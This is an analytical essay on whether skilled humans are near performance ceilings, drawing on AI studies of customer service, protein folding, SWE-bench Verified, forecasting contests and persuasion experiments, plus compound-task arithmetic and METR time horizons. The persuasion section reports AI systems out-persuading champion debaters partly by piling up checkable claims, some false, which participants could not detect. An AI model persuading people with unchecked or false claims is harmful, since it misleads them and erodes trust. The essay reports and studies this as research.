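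*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. About half of them got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. On average, chats became 1.1% shorter and customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

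The weaker agents gained most here too. The top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers returning. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these top agents worked. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and when the top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages. They probably didn't trust it too much, since they used its suggestions less often than other agents and expressed more doubt about them in a survey.

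This makes the lack of improvement among top agents even weaker evidence for a ceiling. A tool's disruption can offset the benefit of its advice, so a top agent's total gain may be zero or negative even in a job with plenty of room for improvement. Alibaba's numbers don't look like those of a saturated task. About 38% of customers returned with the same problem within three days, and 35% of the customers who gave a rating were dissatisfied. Refund rules and slow sellers, which no agent can do much about, must account for part of that.

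A cleaner test would let an AI system handle a random share of the chats alone and compare its results with those of the top fifth of agents. If the system did better on every measure, that would show there was room to improve on the best agents. If it did no better, the question would still be open, because a later system might do better.

### Records that stand still for years

Results that hardly improve for a long time can also look like a ceiling. The best-known example is protein structure prediction, where progress stalled but later resumed. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict that shape from the sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested their methods every two years on proteins with unpublished structures. Its main score, from 0 to 100, reflects how many amino acids a method places close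 to their true positions.

For about a decade before 2018, the best methods for predicting protein structures scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored close to 60 that year. In 2020, its second version had a median score of about 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all the proteins tested, which is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. Anyone who took 40 as the ceiling in 2016 would have missed more than half of the possible score.

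But everyone in the field knew that much better predictions of protein shapes existed to be found, so they had good reason not to treat the level where progress had stalled as the ceiling. Laboratories could already measure the shapes directly, and experiments had shown that many proteins fold by themselves, so the sequence had to contain most of the necessary information. A sceptic about election forecasting can fairly say that no laboratory has the correct forecast in advance, so stalled progress there could mean something different.

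A plateau in mathematics lasted much longer. The usual way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are themselves two-by-two matrices, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For matrices of complex numbers, 49 remained the record for methods that can be reused on larger matrices in this way. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve programs, had found a method that needs 48.

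Nobody could have known from the 56 years without progress that one more multiplication could be saved. The room left was at least 1 in 49, or about 2%, and it could be larger, because finding a method with 48 multiplications doesn't prove that 47 is impossible. A 2% gain after half a century is what you would expect from a nearly saturated task, but it would be a poor guide to other tasks, since the protein plateau was followed by a gain of more than 100%.

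We also hear more about plateaus that ended than about those that lasted. To estimate how often a plateau is a real limit, someone would have to choose a set of stalled records in advance and wait to see which were broken. Until then, the strongest case for a real limit is one with separate evidence, such as a mathematical proof or, for a boiler, the fixed amount of energy in its fuel.

### When a faulty test creates the ceiling

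Sometimes scores stop rising because the test rejects good work. SWE-bench Verified was for some time one of the main measures of how well AI systems could program. It is a set of 500 real problems from software projects. An AI system has to change the code to fix each one, and automatic tests check the fix.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If those tests rejected a perfect programmer's solutions to all 82, the programmer would score only about 84%. Someone who saw only that AI systems had scores near 84% might mistake this flaw in the test for a limit on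 programming skill.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that would reject a different correct answer. So a score of 90% wouldn't prove that a system was better than the perfect programmer at 84%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

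Protein structure prediction had plateaued until AlphaFold provided a better method. The ceiling in SWE-bench Verified comes from errors in its tests, so removing it requires correcting the tests, however well models program. The same problem affects measures of human work. If a hospital records only whether patients leave alive, nearly every surgeon doing minor operations will have a perfect score. The hospital would have to record pain, complications and recovery time to find out whether some surgeons were better than others.

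### Counting successes or failures

Even with a good test and a known ceiling, how much room a task seems to have left can depend on the scale. Suppose a pharmacy fills 20,000 prescriptions a year and gets 95% of them right, and a new system raises that to 99.95%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 99.95% | +4.95 percentage points |
| Correct prescriptions | 19,000 | 19,990 | about 5% more |
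| Wrong prescriptions | 1,000 | 10 | 100 times fewer |

The pharmacy had little room to improve if we count successes, since even perfect work could have added only about 5%. But it had room to cut its failures a hundredfold, and it has now done so.

The change is large by the Elo formula. If each prescription were a game against the chance of error, a 95% success rate would correspond to a lead of about 511 points, and a 99.95% rate to about 1,320. The difference is more than four steps, compared with two and a half in the whole of tic-tac-toe. The formula depends on the ratio of successes to failures, which grows very quickly as failures become rare.

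Which scale to use depends on how much harm a failure does. If a shop prints 20,000 leaflets and 1,000 come out slightly crooked, the owner can reprint those, so a perfect printer would save about 5% of the paper. A wrong prescription can kill someone, so a pharmacy's customers have good reason to care about the number of failures. Rare failures also matter in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil all the work around it. A sceptic's claim that people are already 95% of the way to the ceiling is therefore incomplete, because the last 5% may be worth almost nothing or may be the main reason to want a better worker.

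## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the claim

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They particularly have in mind teams of humans, especially teams with simple automated tools.

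The word "meaningfully" allows for minor human failings such as poor calibration and limited patience, though they say it isn't clear how much to allow. An AI system that won only because it never got tired of arguing might therefore not count against the second prediction. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, proposed a clearer test for the first prediction. AI would have to beat superforecasters who had no AI assistance, or get a lower Brier score than a well-regarded platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions. Khoja gave a 60% chance of this happening by the end of November 2026.

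### How much a small forecasting error can cost

The *Brier score* is the squared error from the guessing game with the coloured balls, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

If an event has a true probability of 0.8, a perfect forecaster says 0.8 and still expects an irreducible error of

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

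If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.17. Always saying 50% would give 0.25, and the best possible forecast would give 0.16. The forecaster has therefore achieved 0.08 of the possible 0.09 improvement, so r, the share achieved, is about 0.89. A sceptic could reasonably call that close to the ceiling.

The last 0.01 can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a market sells contracts for 70p that pay £1 if the event happens, and a bettor knows that the true probability is 0.8. The *Kelly rule* gives the stake that makes her capital grow fastest in the long run. For this contract, the share of her capital to stake is

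(true probability − price) / (1 − price) = (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3

When she wins, her capital grows by a factor of 8/7, and when she loses, she keeps two-thirds of it. She wins 80% of the time, so her typical growth per bet is

(8/7)^0.8 × (2/3)^0.2 ≈ 1.026

or about 2.6%. If she makes 100 such bets one after another and wins 80 of them, she ends with about 13 times the money she started with.

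She could also be unlucky. The chance that she wins 75 bets or fewer is about one in eight, and even 75 wins would leave her with slightly less than she started with. She also needs people to keep selling at 70p, and they may stop when they notice that they keep losing. Still, a gap of 0.01, which looks negligible in a table of Brier scores, is here the difference between making a fortune and only breaking even.

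### AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions it uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters. It generates the "dataset" questions automatically from published figures, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and often concern one-off events that call for more judgment.

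AI systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested. In spring 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017, or about one year of progress, and extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

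In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The institute still calls the overall result parity rather than a win for AI, because the margins of error overlap so much.

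The human scores are the weakest part of this comparison. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the newest AI systems haven't answered any of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for how hard each set of questions was. If it overestimates how hard the recent questions were, the AI systems look better than they are. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a fixed human score. The company has an interest in saying so, but the institute lists the same problem as a caveat and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

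The preliminary rankings should also be treated with some caution. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that only one still did in April, after more questions had been resolved.

The market questions have a different problem, because entrants receive the current market price before they forecast and a program could do well by repeating it. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), compared the entrants with that price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

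This is fairly good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. A market price combines the judgments of many people who lose money when they are wrong, so it is like the judgment of a large human team, although some of the traders are now programs. If the best AI systems are given that price and still can't clearly improve on it, they haven't meaningfully outperformed the team. But they may be slightly better, with too few questions settled so far to show it.

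Other claims of parity come from tests on events that were already over. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes one system that scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111 on old ForecastBench questions. In a test like this, a search can turn up an article written after the event, so the system can read the answer instead of predicting it. ForecastBench itself avoids this by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the result.

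### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus ran a test in early 2026 that fits the prediction better, because trained humans and AI systems answered the same questions during the same months. Metaculus formed a team of ten professional forecasters and another of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Both teams answered 99 questions from a tournament covering politics, business, technology and other topics, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

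The humans won narrowly. On Metaculus's head-to-head score, zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the humans did better. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the difference could easily be due to chance. They had averaged −20.03 in the previous match, in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals lost almost all of their lead in less than a year, after four earlier tournaments in which the bots had shown no clear improvement relative to them.

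The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for questions about elections and wars. Metaculus warns that these smaller samples don't support firm conclusions. In its individual rankings, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

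A few months later, bots beat the humans outright in a looser contest. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI had taken the top two places. Hundreds of entrants had to predict, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the truth for the longest time.

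Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The result surprised Metaculus users, who in July had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Humans had taken the first two places in the spring Cup.

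But a Cup has only about fifty questions, and if hundreds of equally good forecasters entered, one would still finish first. Only two of the ten best humans in the spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer. The Hindustan Times gives the final placings without the margins, and it doesn't mention whether the bots could see the human entrants' forecasts. If they could, some of their accuracy may have come from the people they beat. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results", although its author works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring.

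The Cup is also a contest between individuals, who aren't necessarily the best in the world, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. So the earlier match on 99 questions is better evidence about the prediction, even though its result was less dramatic.

Betting profits are harder to interpret. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. At a gain of 2.6% per bet, as in the example above, that would take about 425 successive bets, or two a day. Someone could therefore get rich with a modest edge and software that constantly searches for mispriced contracts. A bettor who makes $1.94 million also gets more attention than those who lose their $35. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money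 and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

### Can forecasters get much better?

Members of the AI Futures Project think past improvements in forecasting are a reason to expect more. Around 1985, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure the accuracy of political forecasts, and he later identified superforecasters, who did better than anyone before them. Around 2015, Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's forecasts so that the crowd would beat any single member by a wider margin. Software for building probability models then became available to anyone.

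Some of these gains were large. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But a series of past improvements doesn't show how much more improvement is possible.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses some evidence that forecasters are already close to the limit of possible skill. In 2010, Daniel Reeves and his co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. If thousands of people betting their own money can barely improve on a simple model, perhaps the remaining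 error is due to chance.

Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, because nobody would watch a contest with a known winner. They use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. In those games, the best market had an average error of 13.0 points, against 13.5 for the model that used only home advantage and the teams' records. So the markets didn't gain much more of an advantage when the teams were unevenly matched.

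World events seem more predictable than football. According to Alexander, guessing 50% every time gave a Brier score 0.04 worse than the markets' in football and 0.13 worse than the professionals' on Metaculus. Since that guess always scores 0.25 on yes-or-no questions, the professionals averaged about 0.12. A Brier score can't be below zero, so they had achieved at least 0.13/0.25, or 52%, of the possible gain, and r could be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.

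Alexander asks how well AI would forecast if it improved on people by as much as earlier advances did. On a scale where professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, AI would reach 56 if it improved as much as markets do on simple models, 65 if as much as the strongest forecasting team did on ordinary superforecasters, and 85 if as much as chess programs did on grandmasters. He admits that he did much of the arithmetic roughly and with AI help. The comparisons also don't measure the ceiling for world events, so they are better as illustrations than as estimates.

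He then converts the scores into more familiar probabilities. When an event that the market puts at 50% does happen, the three hypothetical AI systems would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. Even the small average shift to 54% can come from much larger corrections to individual forecasts. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 64% to half of the events that the market puts at 50%, and 36% to the other half. She will also average about 54% on the ones that happen. If she bets by the Kelly rule, her capital will grow by about 4% a bet, faster than in the earlier example.

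Some of the room for superhuman skill may come from facts that people could use but don't have time to find. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's AI read election results in Amharic on the Ethiopian electoral board's website for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. This is like noticing the lamp in the guessing game. The same AI systems fail to open some web pages that any person can read, so they can still be improved in simple ways.

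As worded, Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction still holds. The best AI systems have caught up with trained humans, but neither ForecastBench nor the match between the two Metaculus teams shows that AI has meaningfully overtaken them. That isn't yet much support for premise 2. We would expect parity in 2026 whether AI will soon pass the best humans or stop at human level, because it has to reach human level first in either case. Alexander thinks we will probably know which within a year or two, and puts the chance that AI goes far beyond top humans at about 70%.

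All of these tests used questions that could be settled within months. The Cup has a horizon of about four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test predictions made years ahead. Another gap is conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried these about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse than on ordinary questions. Conditional questions are important for planning because a planner needs to know what each option would lead to.

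Future tests also need some superforecasters who work without AI. Many forecasters already use AI for research, so a test could otherwise end in a tie because both sides rely on the same models.

### Persuading strangers by text

The early evidence on persuasion was mixed. A 2023 review found AI no more persuasive than people on average. A 2025 experiment with GPT-4 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues suggested that a chatbot could match or beat ordinary people at persuasion in conversation. But the prediction is about trained humans, not ordinary people.

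*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. An AI system or a human, assigned at random, then tried to persuade them in a text chat. The researchers didn't tell participants which it was. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

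The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to champion debaters. To find good amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited the top tenth. Each of the 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the best performer won £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

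| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

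The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. (The AI's lead in that row comes from the second experiment alone, so the last two columns don't add up to the same total as in the other rows.) Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none did better than the AI average.

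These results show substantial room for superhuman persuasion in short text chats about policy, where coached debating champions were at least four points below what was possible. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor first say that people are near the limit in persuasion generally, then narrow their prediction to persuading people to act against their self-interest. The general claim is wrong for these chats.

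Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points. A campaign that wanted to change opinions lastingly would probably have to talk to the same people repeatedly, and the experiments don't show whether that works.

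### Speed, facts and patience

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could say in the time available. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems to the debaters' pace and told them to write messages of about the same length. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

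The slower AI also made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims explained about 89% of the variation in how persuasive a group was. This is a correlation between averages, so it doesn't prove that facts alone caused the differences in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI also changed the length, speed and content of its messages together. But participants' ratings fit the explanation that facts mattered. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, about twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well it understood them.

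The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner gave them false information. An honest persuader who stops to check a figure may be at a disadvantage in this kind of conversation.

Patience explains much less of the AI's advantage. The slowed AI kept its conversations going for about as many turns as the fast one (6.4 against 6.5) and for more turns than the coached debaters (4.7), yet it was no more persuasive than they were. The humans also didn't become less effective as they held more conversations. The AI showed no sign of superior skill within a single message of ordinary length, since it was about as persuasive as a coached champion when both had the same number of words and the same time to write them.

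This is an awkward answer to the question about slack. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow but argue that speed is irrelevant in most areas. Here speed decided the result, even though a chat about policy doesn't require rapid calculation. They could reply that typing speed is a minor limitation and that a person with better equipment would catch up. The experiments don't rule that out. Each human worked alone, and the chat program blocked copying and pasting and stopped them from typing while they waited for an answer. A team of three debaters with a file of prepared paragraphs might have sent many more facts. Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mentioned teams with simple tools, so testing their prediction requires a comparison with such a team.

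Text chats between strangers also favour a fast writer. Speed would help less in speech, because nobody can take in 294 words in a second. A doctor or an old friend may also persuade people through trust that a stranger lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues leave both speech and persuasion by trusted people for further research.

### Does giving to charity count?

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI system or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, participants gave 6.6p more on average after talking to a canvasser and 21.3p more after talking to the AI, an increase over three times as large. The researchers found no remaining effect from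 either when they offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later.

This shows that AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers. But it doesn't test the second prediction, because people often give to charity willingly and are glad they did. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection in their essay, more than a year before Hackenburg and colleagues published their results. They were discussing an earlier evaluation in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. Such tests, they said, don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous. The £1 at stake in the newer study is no better a test of whether AI can persuade people to act against their self-interest.

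In the experiments, 48% of participants who at first opposed the position they were to discuss supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. Overcoming opposition is a closer test of the prediction, but participants risk nothing by changing a survey answer. Someone about to hand over their savings has a much stronger reason to stop and ask a friend.

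The second prediction therefore remains open. It is also harder to test than the first, because people who agree to something usually believe at the time that it is a good idea. Researchers would need a choice that is clearly worse whatever the person's values. For example, they could offer participants two savings accounts that differ only in the interest rate, and ask AI systems and experienced salespeople to argue for the one with the lower rate. If almost nobody chose it, whether an AI or a salesperson argued for it, the ceiling on persuasion would be low and human persuaders would already be near it. If the salespeople persuaded 5% of participants and the AI persuaded 20%, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the kind of persuasion that matters most to their case.

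## How small gains multiply in tasks with many steps

The tests of forecasting and persuasion measured performance on single, short tasks, but much important work is longer. To bring a new drug to patients, a company has to find a promising molecule, manufacture it, test it on animals and people, and satisfy a regulator, and a serious mistake at any stage can waste the rest. This is a *compound task*, meaning one with many steps whose results combine into one outcome. The sceptic's opponents can reply that even if skilled people have almost no headroom on each step of such a task, they may have a lot on the whole.

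### From one step to a hundred

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is p × p, and the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
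| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time has at most one percentage point left to gain per step, so each step could fairly be called saturated. But the same worker completes the 100-step task only 37% of the time, which may leave up to 63 points to gain on the full task. A worker who gets each step right 99.9% of the time is less than one point better per step but completes the task 90% of the time.

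The last column comes from setting pⁿ equal to one half and solving for n:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

The approximation works because −ln(p) is close to 1 − p when p is close to 1. The bottom of the fraction, 1 − p, is the failure rate, so a worker who fails a tenth as often can complete tasks about ten times as long. As with the pharmacy's wrong prescriptions, the number of failures matters much more than the number of successes.

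Small gains multiply in tasks where one failure spoils the rest, as when a single wrong connection stops a circuit from working. They don't multiply in every long job. If a shop assistant makes a mistake with one of 100 customers, the other 99 still get good service, so an assistant who is 1% better with each customer is only about 1% better over the day.

Delays can multiply too. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on how AI might affect research, gives the example of a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each step. The project then takes four times as long.

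### An experiment with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. The researchers then measured how many steps language models could carry out in a row. A model may fail a long task because it can't work out what to do (planning) or because it makes a mistake while doing it (execution). To measure only execution, the researchers gave the models the plan and all the necessary facts.

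Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the researchers gave it a word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If "grape" stood for 12 and "chair" for −40, a model given those words in that order should have answered 12 and then −28.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by the fifteenth turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models completed more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the small ones were nearly perfect at a single step.

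The models did worse than the formula predicts partly because they became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Very large models showed the effect too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

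In the last experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The right-hand column below shows the accuracy per step that would produce this result if the steps were independent.

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 99.948% |
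| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 99.814% |

These four models would score almost the same on a test of single additions, but on long lists GPT-5 could go about five times as far as Claude Sonnet 4 and 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results from 2025 support the arithmetic, but they don't show room for superhuman skill. Someone with an ordinary spreadsheet can add 2,176 numbers without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where there are many possible actions and often several good plans. To support the compound-task reply, we would need a long task on which skilled people with tools still fail often.

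### Quality that multiplies across workers

The economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on the same multiplication in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to a rubber booster-rocket seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, each worker in a firm does one task, and the worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after that task. The firm's output is proportional to all the workers' values of q multiplied together. The model therefore covers slightly shoddy work as well as complete failure.

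Good workers are therefore worth most alongside other good workers. Suppose two workers have a q of 0.9, two have a q of 0.6, and each product needs two workers. If the good workers form one pair and the weak workers the other, the two products are worth 0.81 and 0.36 of their full value, or 1.17 in total. Two mixed pairs would produce 0.54 each, or 1.08 in total. Kremer used this effect to help explain why modest differences in skill could go with very large differences in wages and output between countries.

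In the model, the result also depends heavily on how many steps an AI system takes over. One example has 100 workers, each with a success rate of 99%, and an AI system with a success rate of 99.9%.

| Steps given to the AI system | Chance that the whole succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 36.6% |
| 1 | 36.9% |
| 50 | 57.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% |

A perfect system that did a single step would raise the chance only to 37.0%. So the compound-task reply is weak against someone who expects AI to help with a few parts of a job while people do the rest, but much stronger if AI systems can run whole projects.

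### Testing the constant failure rate

The formula pⁿ assumes that the steps are independent and equally reliable. Researchers have tested this on AI systems using data from METR, a research non-profit. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks. A system's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time.

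Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They put the best system's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. That fits the compound-task reply, since steadily falling failure rates would let systems complete steadily longer tasks.

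In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that each system has a constant chance of failing during every minute that a human would need for the task. This simple rule could explain much of the data. Under it, a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. A system that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks.

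Under this rule, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

| AI system | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 min | 2 h 17 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| *Constant failure rate* | | | *0.32* |

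All these figures come from METR's original set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed the pair for GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is fairly close to Ord's prediction, but Claude Opus 4.5 is far from it. Given its 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes instead of 27.

The measurements are rough. METR gave a range of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. At the bottom of that range, the ratio would be 0.25. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised the estimate to 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. In March, it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons, and the correction shortened them by up to 20%, as METR explained in a note on its modelling assumptions. But even a 20% cut to the original figure would raise Opus 4.5's ratio only to about 0.12 if the 80% horizon stayed the same.

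In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

chance of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/a)ᵏ)

Here a sets the time scale, and k determines whether the failure rate stays constant (k = 1) or falls as the task goes on (k below 1). The estimate of k was about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to the recent figures. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose k appeared to be no lower than that of other systems even though its 80% horizon was unusually short relative to its 50% horizon.

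### Mixed difficulty and recovered mistakes

A falling failure rate might mean that a system that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. But it can also appear when the failure rate on each individual task is constant. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Averaged over all the tasks, its 80% horizon is 21 minutes and its 50% horizon is 111 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The failure rate seems to fall because the system fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its remaining successes are almost all on easy ones.

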